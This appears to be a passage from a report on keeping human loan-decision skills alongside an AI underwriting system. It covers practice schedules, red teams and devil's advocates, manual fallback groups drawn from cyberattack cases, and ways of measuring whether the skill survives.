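The rule about returning works only while somebody is still current. At the start only one person is, so she would have to bring the other two judges up to standard before the lender could enforce the rule. Until then, if she were away for long, the lender would need an outside underwriter. Once all three are current, the manager should avoid letting two of them lapse in the same quarter.

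A good AI makes this schedule harder to justify. In a model by Gan and Gan, skilled people catch fewer additional errors while the automated checker works well, so the organization has less reason to pay for practice. It may then catch fewer errors when the checker fails than an organization with a worse checker would. Practice is less likely to disappear in the first busy month if the lender puts the minimum for practice in writing and lets only the manager's boss lower it.

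### Where a schedule can go wrong

Rotating too many people through the hard cases would give the lender a team of proficient generalists and no experts. The judges should stay in their posts for years and rotate only between working with the AI and working without it. Newer officers can spend a month with the complaints handler or the compliance officer, preferably after they have learned to judge ordinary loans, because until then each month away delays their learning the skill they most need.

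On-call teams can lose information at each handover. Suppose a borrower tells the judge on duty on Friday that a suspicious transfer was the company's payroll. If the judge doesn't write this down, Monday's judge may start again from the AI's warning and keep the money frozen past another payday. The simplest remedy is for whoever opens a case to finish it, even after their week on duty has ended. When that isn't possible, they should leave a note of the evidence they have seen, what they still need to find out and when the borrower needs an answer.

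A schedule can also end up measuring only attendance. The aviation rules differ in what they count. For charter and commuter flights, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 135.247 Pilot qualifications* requires the pilot in command to have made the three takeoffs and landings as "sole manipulator of the flight controls", but the airline rule doesn't contain those words. Gan and Gan argue more generally that neither hours of training nor a human click on each decision is evidence that anyone has learned anything.

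At the lender, a busy officer could meet the target of six applications by choosing easy ones or by asking a chatbot about each. The manager should assign the cases and count only those where the officer recorded a decision and a reason before seeing the AI's. An officer who completes all six but gets four wrong still needs more practice.

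## Using red teams and appointed critics

The monthly practice cases train people to reach their own decisions. A red team is a group that an organization appoints to attack a plan, system or conclusion and find its faults. Its members get narrower practice because they always start from somebody else's answer. Like someone checking a decision, a critic has to go back to the evidence and doubt the obvious reading of it. But a critic can show that the AI had poor grounds for refusing the bakery a loan without working out whether the lender should have approved it. Someone could also criticize refusals for years without ever handling an application from start to finish.

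Managers use the term "red team" for three very different arrangements. A manager may ask one person in a meeting to play devil's advocate against whatever the group favors. Some intelligence services have a standing unit that argues against their own assessments. AI developers and their customers have testers who feed a system strange or hostile inputs to see how it fails. At the lender, testers might submit invented applications with missing pages, forged bank statements or the same insurance payment under five different labels.

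| Form | Explaining a past decision | Checking a decision | Doing the work without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic in a meeting | Very little | Some, if the critic reads the evidence beforehand | None |
| Standing unit that argues the opposite case | Some, if it can open the original records | Yes, if it also has to say which answer is right | None |
| Group that tests an AI for failures | Some, because testers learn which inputs change the result | Only if they judge real cases as well as invented ones | None |

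### What appointed critics do for a group

Researchers have tested two ways of building criticism into a group's decision. In devil's advocacy, some members attack a proposal but don't have to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, they also draw up a rival proposal from opposite assumptions, and the group debates the two. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986) had groups of business students work on a strategic problem using one of these methods or ordinary discussion aimed at consensus. Groups that used either kind of criticism made better recommendations and brought out better assumptions than the consensus groups. But the consensus groups were happier, more willing to keep working together and more accepting of their decisions.

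The evidence is less clear on which kind of criticism works better. Dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions in the 1986 study, but Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found the reverse in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, which gave 25 groups a complex planning task. The devil's advocacy groups also took longer to produce a plan. In *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, Schweiger and Finger (1984) had warned that earlier findings were equivocal and that the order in which people received the material might have affected the results.

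The case for having some criticism is stronger. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, explain that past studies had compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with an expert-based approach that involved no conflict. The result is encouraging for the lender, because a loan officer who reads the AI's paragraph of reasons is in much the same position as someone who gets unchallenged advice from an expert.

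Later experiments suggest that people discount a critic who is only playing a part. *How to make the best decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes one in which the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues had people discuss a compensation case. Each participant learned that two others in the group shared her preference for a low sum. In some groups a third person argued for a high sum, and participants believed either that this person meant it or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The experimenters had programmed the arguments in advance, so they were identical in both versions. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had heard a devil's advocate mostly came up with more support for the view they already held, whereas sincere dissent tends to make people consider other views.

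In a follow-up, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) looked at the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. Varol (2018) summarizes this research as showing that groups with an appointed devil's advocate did about as well as groups with no dissenter, and that only sincere dissent improved the results. Sincere dissent worked better than the assigned role even when everyone knew that the devil's advocate really believed the assigned position. Nemeth explained in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that you can't properly argue with someone who is pretending.

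Schwenk and Nemeth studied different questions, so their results don't contradict each other. Schwenk compared judgments made with and without a critic, and a critic can improve a judgment just by pointing out something the others had missed. Nemeth held the arguments constant and varied only whether listeners thought the speaker meant them. The compensation case in that experiment also has no correct sum, so the results can't show whether sincere dissent made anyone more accurate. An appointed critic who just repeats familiar objections probably hasn't helped, but one who finds the insurer's letter in the bakery's file has, whether or not colleagues think the critic is sincere.

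The lender should therefore look for real disagreement before it appoints anyone. De Dreu and Weingart also cite an experiment in which teams made better decisions when members had disagreed before the discussion began. If each person writes down a view of the case before discussing it, the manager will find out whether anyone already thinks the refusal was wrong. That person should present this as their own opinion, because calling them the devil's advocate would give colleagues a reason to take the objection less seriously.

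### Israel's standing critics

For about fifty years, Israeli military intelligence has had a standing office whose job is to argue against the prevailing assessment. A commission of inquiry recommended it after Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, when Israeli intelligence had judged a war unlikely. The office is known as Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase for the opposite view.

Appointed critics have sometimes been right. During the 2006 war in Lebanon, a missile hit an Israeli naval vessel and killed four people. The crew had not switched on the ship's missile defenses because naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, had such a weapon. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's advocacy and cyber security*, the devil's advocate had argued from intelligence reports that Hezbollah did have it. The article presents this as a case where the devil's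 advocate unit made an impact, even though the ship sailed with its defenses off.

The fullest account of the unit's history is a Hebrew book from 2023, which Kobi Michael reviews in INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*. The book concludes that the unit has worked best when the head of military intelligence trusted the person in charge of it. A critic who upsets people for long enough may lose access to the discussions where analysts form their views, and then can't react in time. Analysts also complain that the critics don't know the material well enough. The book accepts that this is sometimes true and predicts that it will get worse as the volume of data grows, because a small office can read only a shrinking share of the analysts' material. The authors saw internal documents, but they aren't entirely detached, since the head of military intelligence wrote the introduction and gave them an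 award.

Larry Hanauer and Michael Connell, who work for an American defense research institute, report in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (2024) that by 2023 the unit had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists. They consider this too few people to test assessments of all the threats Israel faces.

On October 7, 2023, militants led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel and killed about 1,200 people. The head of the Israeli military's Devil's Advocate unit had warned that something like this could happen. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* lists four warnings: written notes on September 21 and 26, a speech at an annual intelligence meeting on the 26th, and a discussion with the head of military intelligence on the 27th, ten days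 before the attack. The officer disputed the common belief that Hamas wanted quiet. He expected it to start a confrontation soon because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering.

This account comes from a report by Israel's Channel 12 and a letter that the officer wrote in December, two months after the attack. Hanauer and Connell rely on the same reporting, so they don't independently confirm it. The officer wrote that his notes had gone to all the decision-makers in the army and the government, but that doesn't show how many of them read them. The quoted passages give no date or method of attack. A sergeant in another intelligence unit had more concrete evidence and warned that Hamas had been training for a specific invasion plan. With staff to search for such evidence, the devil's advocate might have combined it with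 his own argument.

Hanauer and Connell doubt that a bigger unit would have changed anything, because senior officers were so reluctant to believe anything that contradicted their view of Hamas. Jones and Pinfold (2025), in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, also blame deference to prevailing assumptions and to the priorities of the prime minister's office. Hanauer and Connell found no senior leader who requested an alternative analysis before the early hours of October 7, when the army's chief of staff asked for a review questioning the usual assumption.

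Official inquiries have not settled the matter. The army's own investigation concluded that intelligence had vastly underestimated Hamas for many years, according to DW. An expert panel then reviewed 25 of the army's investigations and rejected five, including the one on this mistaken belief, according to JNS's *IDF chief takes first step toward holding brass accountable for Oct 7*. The army's first investigations also omitted how officers handled intelligence about Hamas's attack plans from 2018 onwards. In late 2025 the chief of staff appointed a retired general, Roni Numa, to investigate this, according to The Times of Israel's *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF’s handling of intel on Hamas attack*. Numa was still at work in July 2026. Three years after the attack, Israelis were still waiting for a state commission of inquiry, and government critics worried that evidence would disappear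 in the meantime, according to Helm (2026) in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*.

The September warnings show that a standing critic can be right, put the case in writing and reach the head of the service without changing the decision. They aren't enough to assess the unit's judgment in general, because nobody has published a count of its false alarms.

### When disagreeing is part of the job

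That count matters because leaders have a reason to ignore someone whose job is to disagree. In an abstract reproduced in Red Teams' *The Devil's Advocate in Intelligence*, the historian Eyal Pascovich writes that a devil's advocate sometimes presents the contrary view artificially, to encourage doubt. A listener then can't tell whether an objection is a real warning.

The lender would have the same difficulty. Suppose 10 of every 100 refusals are wrong. A critic who objects to all 100 tells the manager nothing, because the chance that any one of them is wrong is still 10%. Another critic, who objects only when the evidence warrants it, might object to 8 of the 10 wrong refusals and 9 of the 90 right ones. Of those 17 objections, 8 are correct, so a refusal this critic objects to has a 47% chance of being wrong, and the manager has good reason to reopen the file.

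American intelligence officials, who had also failed to foresee the 1973 war, ran into this problem soon after it. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes how William Colby, the director of central intelligence, asked for an automatic way to challenge the consensus. His staff spent most of 1974 on a proposal. Many of the managers they interviewed thought analysts should question one another from the start, without a separate group to do it for them. Some thought a devil's advocate would drift towards extreme positions because everyone knew it was an act. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary view that the analysts themselves had no grounds for accepting. The officials never set up the system, but the effort influenced later ones, including a red team the CIA created after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

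The book on the Israeli unit instead judges the critics by whether they make analysts compete to interpret the evidence, not by whether they turn out to be right. That is reasonable for forecasts about an enemy, where leaders mainly need to know how shaky their assumptions are. But the bakery's owner has asked whether the lender should have given her the loan, and the lender can't answer that by showing that its staff debated the evidence.

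### Turning critics into reconstructors

A group that tests AI for failures can stop once it has found one. The lender would have to ask more of the group's members in three ways to prepare them to reconstruct AI-driven decisions.

Red teams need to work on real past decisions. Invented applications help find a type of fault, but testers choose what goes into them, so they never have to discover what happened. Suppose the lender's testers find that the AI mishandles insurance payments, and the data analyst then identifies nine past refusals that involved one. Rerunning those nine with the payment counted as trading income turns four of them into approvals. An underwriter reads the original documents for all nine and concludes that the lender should have approved only three of those four, because the fourth business never won back its customers. Among the other five, she finds one that the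 AI wrongly refused for a different reason. The rerun alone would have picked out one applicant who didn't deserve a loan and missed one who did.

Red teams and appointed critics also need records that don't depend on the AI, or they will share its mistakes. Numa found a similar risk in the Israeli army. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports him saying he was shocked that serious people in its units had believed speech-to-text software could replace the Arabic experts who listened to intercepted conversations. An expert who knows the language and culture may hear something that a transcript leaves out, and if the analysts and the devil's advocate both work from the transcript, they will miss it.

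Finally, they must say what the right decision was, including when they think the AI got it right. "The refusal relies on weak evidence" is incomplete without a conclusion that another judge can test, such as "The lender should have approved $80,000, because the insurance payment replaced two months of normal trade." Members should also say how sure they are, preferably as a percentage. Hanauer and Connell note that Israeli analysts and border observers expressed their warnings in such different ways that senior officials could easily dismiss them. American agencies tie their terms to numbers, and "very likely" means roughly an 80% chance. If a member of the lender's red team marks ten decisions as 80% likely to be wrong and other judges agree about only four, the manager knows to discount that person's confidence.

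Even a red team that meets all three conditions sees only cases that someone has already assembled and decided, so its members still need practice working on cases without the AI. They also need other people to run the model and interpret the logs unless they can do that themselves.

A team of twelve can't spare anyone for a standing unit, and doesn't need one. Each of the three judges already has four difficult practice cases a month, and one of those could be a decision the lender has stood by. The judge would go through the original documents, make the strongest honest case against the decision, and then give a verdict. That would cover 33 decisions over the schedule's 11 months without taking more of the judges' time, although the analyst would need a few hours for the reruns. The manager should choose a mixture of refusals and approvals, most of them probably sound, because the judges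 would learn to expect a mistake if every case contained one.

Someone also has to answer the critics' objections. The manager could have ten working days to accept each one or reject it with reasons, and the manager's boss could read the rejected ones every quarter. This wouldn't force a stubborn manager to listen, just as four warnings didn't force Israel's leaders to, but it would at least leave evidence of who had disagreed and why.

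### Signs that a red team has become a formality

Organizations can keep a red team for years after it has stopped being useful, because having one looks responsible. Marchio quotes Colby's staff on how this can start. They found that managers were most willing to accept the versions of the idea that were "least likely to have a real impact". A general on the staff had suggested putting the devil's advocate's view in an annex and labeling it artificial.

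At the lender, the manager's boss could look for these signs:

- The red team sees cases only after the decision letter has gone out and the time for changing it has passed.
- The people whose work it criticizes choose its cases.
- It works from the AI's summaries because getting the original documents takes too long.
- It objects to nearly everything or to almost nothing. In either case the manager learns little from an objection.
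- Its reports list possible weaknesses but never say which decisions the lender should reverse.
- Over a year, no objection has changed a decision, a rule or the software, and the manager hasn't explained why in writing.
- Its members haven't decided a loan themselves for months.
- It has lost staff while the AI's workload has grown, but managers still mention it whenever someone asks how they check the AI.

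One of these signs alone may have an innocent explanation. If no decision has changed in a year, the AI may have made no mistakes in the cases the red team saw. The lender can check by slipping a few decisions it knows are wrong into the team's cases. The loss of staff is harder to excuse, because the manager can see it happening. The Israeli unit was still holding meetings and sending out notes when it had only one civilian and some reservists left.

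## Keeping a small group that can do the work by hand

A manual reversion cell is a small group that an organization maintains so that it can still do its essential work by hand when it loses the automated system. The members are there mainly to do that work, which includes deciding new cases from scratch, while a designated reconstructor or a red team mostly explains or checks decisions that the AI has already made.

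A small group can't replace the whole system, so the organization has to decide in advance how much work the group will do. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review of an attack on Ireland's health service, quotes the international standard on business continuity, which defines continuity as the ability to keep delivering products and services "at predefined capacity" during a disruption. A manager therefore has to choose which work the group will do, how many cases it will handle a day, and which tools and records that don't depend on the lost system it will use.

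### Closing the breakers in Ukraine

On December 23, 2015, operators at a Ukrainian electricity company saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves as intruders opened circuit breakers, the switches that connect substations to the grid. The intruders attacked three regional companies within about half an hour, opened breakers at more than 50 substations and cut off about 225,000 customers, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). They also disabled the converters that carried commands from the control rooms to the breakers, and tied up one company's call center with thousands of fake calls.

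The companies took their control software offline and sent engineers to work the substations by hand, which restored power within six hours. More than two months later, they still couldn't operate the breakers remotely and were running the substations manually.

*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security training company, and E-ISAC, an information-sharing center for the North American electricity industry, calls the Ukrainian response impressive. It advises other companies to prepare to cut off automated control and operate entirely by hand, and to rehearse for several scenarios.

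This is the clearest success among the well-documented cases, but the engineers had an unusually well-defined job. They had to close particular switches, and customers' lights came on when they did. Their speed is weak evidence about work that needs judgment, such as deciding a loan. The two months afterwards are more relevant to the lender, because a group that prepares for one afternoon of manual work may have to continue for much longer.

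### What Norsk Hydro's pensioners did

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum producer with 35,000 employees, lost its computers to ransomware on March 19, 2019. Ransomware encrypts an organization's files so that criminals can demand payment for unlocking them. The company refused to pay, shut down its whole network and rebuilt it. In the first days everyone worked with pen and paper, and some plants stopped (Briggs, 2019, *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*).

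Most of Hydro's factories could keep running for a while because their machines were not directly connected to the company's main IT platform. But they soon ran into trouble without customer lists or order books, according to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, which draws on interviews with two Hydro managers. Technicians at the plant in Cressona, Pennsylvania, who shape aluminum by pushing it through steel dies, didn't know what to make or which of the company's more than 50,000 dies to use. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* describes how staff asked customers to resend their orders, printed them using old computers from storage, and had salespeople carry the paper to the factory floor.

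A Hydro plant in Lichtervelde, Belgium, worked almost normally through the attack. Its sales manager distrusted the IT system, so every Monday morning he printed all the orders and put them in a ring binder.

Norwegian newspapers ran headlines that pensioners had saved Hydro. Halvor Molland, its head of communications, told the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority that he wouldn't go that far, but that retired workers came back and offered to help. He said some machines were so automated that nobody in the workforce had ever run them by hand. Briggs adds that some volunteers knew the old paper system. At Magnor, east of Oslo, pensioners who lived nearby helped to print and sort orders, according to BloombergQuint. The retired workers therefore supplied rare skills or extra labor, depending on the site. None of these accounts includes the number of retired workers or an estimate of how much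 of the output depended on them.

Bainbridge described a similar dependence on former manual operators, and Hydro was lucky that its own were alive, nearby and willing to help. Molland said the company had sometimes gone too far with automation and that it made sense to put some manual controls back on the machines.

The table shows the recovery of the worst-hit part of the business, which shapes aluminum into products. The figure for the second day comes from Solsvik (2019), *Norsk Hydro Unit Begins Operating at 50% of Capacity After Cyber Attack*. The others come from Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 26* and *Update on cyber attack March 28*, and from a later Hydro notice.

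| Time after the attack | Share of normal |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 50% of capacity |
| 7 days | 70–80% in three units, almost nothing in the fourth |
| 9 days | 80–85% in three units, 40–50% in the fourth |
| More than 3 weeks | 85–90% of normal value, with many workarounds |

These percentages don't measure how much people could do by hand, since Hydro was restoring its computers throughout. Molland said most of the group had to manage for six to eight weeks as if it had thrown its computers and phones out of the window. The first week cost the company an estimated 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner, and its documented losses passed 800 million kroner.

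### Irish hospitals on paper

Ransomware struck the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health service, on May 14, 2021. The HSE switched off all its IT systems to contain the attack. That morning, 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals canceled at least some services, though emergency care continued. PwC, which the HSE's board had hired to review the attack, found that the HSE's plans did not cover losing all its IT for several weeks. Some hospitals had prepared manual methods for particular tasks, and staff at the others had to invent them.

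To order laboratory tests, staff filled in forms by hand and carried them to the laboratory, where someone typed in the details. The results came back in much the same way. PwC concluded that this made delays and mistakes more likely. It also found that the parts of the health service still using paper records were arguably the best prepared for a long outage, though it treated this as a sign of how much they needed to modernize.

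Moore, Khurshid and colleagues (2023) held focus groups with 36 people for *A resilient workforce*. They report that many staff had never kept records on paper, so more experienced colleagues had to train them. Backup systems contained only basic patient data from the last 7 to 15 days, which soon went out of date. Clinicians reconstructed some very high-dose radiotherapy treatments from memory. One clinician described working more than 16 hours a day and, months later, still waking at four in the morning in a cold sweat about what they had done.

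Participants felt that the attack had stressed staff more than the whole pandemic had. They came from the services the attack had hit hardest and had chosen to take part, so they may not be typical. But a manager should take the exhaustion seriously, because people in a group of three or four have few colleagues to relieve them.

Staff could not treat most radiotherapy patients by hand, because the machines needed software to load each patient's treatment plan. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* (Flavin, O'Toole and colleagues, 2022) reports that the attack interrupted treatment for 513 patients. Hospitals had lost the lists of who was in treatment and how many sessions each person had completed, so they used the national media to ask patients to phone in, asked family doctors for letters, and searched confidential waste bins for records. Private hospitals, whose systems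 still worked, took the emergencies.

The table gives the treatment gaps in working days. The most urgent patients had cancers for which a longer course of treatment is known to worsen the outcome.

| Center | Most urgent patients | Next most urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Dublin (three sites) | 1–3 days | 3–6 days |
| Cork | Median 6, range 6–17 | Median 10, range 6–13 |
| Galway | Median 6, range 4–9 | Median 8, range 7–8 |

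All five public centers were treating patients again after 11 working days. In early June, when they began to plan treatment for new patients, they were at 50% of capacity. They made up for lost sessions by treating people six days a week and sometimes adding a session. Flavin and colleagues measured the delays but not what happened to the patients afterwards, so it is unclear how much lasting harm the delays did.

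A month after the attack, the HSE had restored about half of its software applications. By September 21 it had restored 1,075 of 1,087. Recovery would probably have taken much longer if the attackers had not released the decryption key six days after the attack.

### A skill the navy stopped teaching

The Irish staff who had never used paper had joined after the computers were introduced. The US Navy, by contrast, chose to stop teaching celestial navigation, the method of finding a ship's position from the sun and stars. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) reports that the navy's university training program dropped it in 2000 and the Naval Academy in 2006. The academy brought it back in 2015 on orders from the head of the navy, partly because of cyberattacks, though Arneson considers ordinary faults in satellites or electrical systems a more likely cause of failure.

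The academy's navigation course spends three hours on the subject, with slides, homework and tests. Nearly 600 midshipmen a year also encounter it on summer training boats. Three hours may be enough to learn what the method involves, but probably not to navigate a ship with it. A lender could make the same mistake by giving its small group an afternoon's briefing on underwriting and counting the members as trained.

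A naval instructor says in KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* that even a skilled celestial navigator can find a ship's position only to within about 1.5 miles, while GPS is accurate to within feet. That error is tolerable in mid-ocean but dangerous near a harbor. The lender's manager should similarly decide which loans are safe to judge with rougher methods. The group might approve $20,000 on bank statements and a phone call, but hold a $150,000 application until it can get the full credit file.

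### The outages of 2026

On September 3, 2026, the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. *Industry providers aimed to automate everything until the bots went down* (2026), an article by Backspace Technologies, which sells phone services, reports that Claude was down for nearly three hours and ChatGPT for just over two. The suppliers gave different causes. An organization that had planned to switch from one chatbot to another could have found both unavailable. It also could not have repaired either one, which *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* (Slater-Robins, 2026) identifies as a new difficulty for recovery plans.

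There is little published evidence of what office staff did in those three hours, but many probably waited. That would often have been sensible, since a loan decision that takes three hours by hand would have been ready just as the AI came back.

Two larger outages followed in November. On November 12, Microsoft's online office services failed worldwide for about a day. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped every departing flight in the United States for more than four hours. Roda notes in *When nobody checks the work* that nobody has linked either outage to AI. Both followed routine network changes, but they are still useful evidence of what people do when a shared system stops working.

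Kerner (2026) reports in *When Microsoft went down, the phone picked up the slack* that some companies kept in touch with customers and partners by telephone during the Microsoft outage. But a telephone is a good backup only if it doesn't run on the system that failed. The HSE lost its networked phones along with its email, and its staff turned to mobiles, older phone lines and fax. The FAA's backup communications ran on the same network as its main ones, so one fault disabled both. The lender's cell should have mobile phones and a printed list of numbers.

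### The organizations that nobody writes about

Organizations that cope with an attack get written about more than those that don't. Hydro held daily press conferences and let journalists into its control rooms. Briggs's article appeared on the website of Microsoft, which had helped Hydro recover and sells such help. A firm that kept quiet or went out of business would have left much less to study. Jo De Vliegher, Hydro's chief information officer, told BloombergQuint that such an attack would be "lethal" in a company whose staff were unwilling to work overtime and change jobs. Companies like that are probably missing from the literature.

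*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) identifies 132 kinds of harm to patients in 59 published studies and draws on another 184 reports from Reddit. The published harms were mostly in emergency medicine, surgery and cancer care, while harms in psychiatry, neurology and obstetrics came up more often on Reddit. The researchers note that hospitals may silence staff during an attack and that the outage can disable the system for reporting harm. Reddit posts are hard to verify, but the difference suggests that published cases miss some kinds of failure.

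We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often a manual cell works. Comparisons within a single attack are more trustworthy, because the same organization reported on the units that coped and those that didn't. Lichtervelde had its orders on paper, while Cressona did not. Irish services with paper records kept running better than those without them. Even here, people tell the story of the ring binder because it worked, and another manager's binder may have been three months old. But both comparisons suggest that up-to-date records matter at least as much as skilled people.

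### When to pause instead

A small group that can do the work by hand shouldn't do everything it can. The FAA grounded flights, and the Irish hospitals mostly suspended radiotherapy until they could do it safely or send patients elsewhere. A mistake in either case could have killed someone. The hospitals then produced a national list of priorities so that each center didn't have to argue about which patients should go first.

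Pausing is better for the lender if a delay would cost less than the extra mistakes people make by hand. Suppose that deciding without the AI raises the chance of approving a bad loan by two percentage points, and that a bad loan loses the lender $40,000 on average. Working by hand then costs an extra $800 per application, plus the staff's time. The bakery could wait a week for its second oven and lose far less than that, but a haulage firm that needs money by Friday to pay its drivers might lose far more.

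An AI also makes pausing cheaper than it was for the hospitals. Their staff had to treat patients at weekends to catch up, but the lender's AI could decide a week's applications in minutes once it was running again. The main cost of leaving an ordinary application in the queue is therefore the delay itself. (This isn't true if the lender switched the AI off because its decisions were wrong. In that case someone has to find the fault before the AI is allowed near the queue.)

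The lender should also pause if the cell can't get the evidence it needs, such as bank statements, or if nobody who can judge a difficult case is available. It should tell applicants that it has paused and when they will next hear from it, so that they can make other plans, and suggest another lender to anyone who can't wait.

### Sizing the lender's cell

Because most applications can wait, the lender should size its cell by the number of urgent cases a day instead of by its usual volume. It needs:

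people = urgent cases per day × hours per case ÷ working hours per person per day

Suppose the team receives 20 applications a day, 16 ordinary and 4 difficult. In the practice schedule, an experienced person needed two hours for an ordinary application and four for a difficult one. In a real outage they would also have to phone for documents and write everything down, so suppose these times rise to three and six hours. If five of the day's applications are urgent, four ordinary and one difficult, they would take 18 hours. If each person can spend six hours a day on cases, the team would need three people to handle these five applications, which are 25% of the normal volume.

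Doing all 20 would take 72 hours of work a day, or the entire team of twelve. Only four of them can judge even an ordinary loan today.

The three would be the people already picked to handle new loans when the AI fails: the second senior underwriter and the two long-serving loan officers. The newer officers can phone applicants and collect documents until they have learned to judge ordinary loans.

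If each member has a 78% chance of being at work and free, all three will be available only 47% of the time. With two members, the cell could handle two ordinary cases and one difficult one a day. Making the reconstructor the substitute raises the chance of having at least three people to 79%, but leaves nobody to investigate the AI when she steps in. Training the newer officers would be better. The cell works office hours, so it doesn't need the five people per post that round-the-clock cover requires.

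| Length of outage | What the cell does | What waits |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | Reviews loans the AI has frozen on suspicion of fraud | All new applications |
| One day to two weeks | Frozen loans first, then about five urgent applications a day | About 15 applications a day |
| More than two weeks | The same, with outside underwriters if the lender can get them | New applications, which the lender stops accepting unless they are urgent |

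Frozen loans come first because the borrower may be unable to pay staff. They are rare enough to fit into the cell's day, though a difficult one would displace one or two urgent applications. The two-week limit is a judgment. By then 150 applications would be waiting, and many would have become urgent.

The cell also needs things to work with:

- **A list of open cases.** It should include phone numbers, amounts, deadlines and any frozen loans. A binder printed on Monday morning would lack 80 applications by Friday morning, so the lender should print a new list every evening and lock it away, since it contains private information.
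- **The lending policy on paper,** with a worksheet for comparing cash with repayments. A laptop that never joins the lender's network could do the arithmetic and print letters.
- **Another way to get evidence.** Applicants can bring in their bank statements, but the lender should arrange in advance how to obtain a credit report by phone.
- **A way to pay.** After the attack on Hydro, banks refused to exchange data with the company in case the infection spread. The lender should agree with its bank how the manager can authorize a payment without the usual system.
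- **Numbered decision forms.** Each should have space for the evidence, the decision and the main reason. Irish hospitals gave patients temporary record numbers, and months later staff were still matching them to the main records.

### Why the cell may not be able to explain the AI

The Ukrainian engineers restored the power in six hours without knowing how the attackers had got in. A different group, led by the US Department of Homeland Security, took another two months to produce a full account of the attack. Doing the work required different knowledge from explaining what the system did, and the companies needed the work done much sooner than they needed the explanation.

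The same would happen at the lender. A capable member of the cell could approve the bakery's loan from the original documents, but that wouldn't reveal why the AI had refused it or whether the same mistake had affected other applicants. Only the systems specialist and the data analyst can find that out, and neither is in the cell.

The difference matters most when the lender has stopped trusting the AI and switched it off. The cell could start deciding urgent loans that day, but everyone the AI had wrongly refused would stay refused until the reconstructor and the analyst found the fault.

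The cell can help them look for it. In a five-day outage it would decide about 25 applications without seeing the AI's answer, and the analyst could run the same 25 through the AI once it was safe. If the cell and the AI disagreed on four, the reconstructor could start with those four files. She would still have to go through the evidence in each one to find out which side was right.

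## Testing whether the ability is still there

The lender now has a named reconstructor, a practice schedule and a small group that can decide loans by hand. These arrangements give people a chance to keep their ability to decide loans without AI, but they don't show whether anyone has. American aviation was in a similar position for years.

### Practice that nobody measured

In January 2013 the FAA, concerned that airline pilots relied too much on automation, encouraged airlines to let them fly by hand more often in training and on ordinary flights. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reported that the FAA had not determined whether airlines were doing so. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but they had no industry-wide figures to support the estimate.

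The auditors visited nine randomly chosen airlines and found only two that analyzed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged flying by hand in normal conditions. One airline told pilots to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, though its senior managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such conditions.

Asking pilots how often they flew by hand would not have shown how well they could still do it. The audit cites a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Their average scores on basic maneuvers ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, below the FAA's standard of 4. Formal checks partly measured the autopilot's performance instead of the pilot's. A pilot who examined others on the FAA's behalf told the auditors that most of them "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can"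 during a graded check, to reduce the risk of a mistake.

The FAA replied that its new training rule required more manual flying. The auditors left their recommendation open because the FAA had not explained how it knew the extra practice would be enough. The audit can't show whether pilots' skills improved or declined after 2013, since nobody had collected the figures. The lender could end up in the same position if it logs completed practice cases but never scores them.

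### Why a better checker can leave less skill

If the lender buys a second AI that is good at checking the first one's refusals, practice becomes harder to justify. Gan and Gan simulated how much skill an organization might lose this way. In their model, people and an automated checker look for the same errors, and each period the organization decides how much practice and training to pay for. They ran the model with a weak, a medium and a strong checker, and made the checker fail after a long period without trouble.

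| Checker | Share of routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a model, not a real organization. The organization with the strong checker starts retraining as soon as the failure begins, so it nearly catches up in the end, but it misses almost four in five errors in the first period.

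The organization gives up practice because skill adds so little while the checker is working. In Gan and Gan's formula, the first unit of skill raises the share of errors caught from 47% to 59% with the weak checker and from 99.1% to 99.4% with the strong one. Once either checker has failed, the same unit raises the share from 13% to 30%. But a working checker has only a 3% chance of failing in the next period, so that benefit counts for little when the organization sets its budget.

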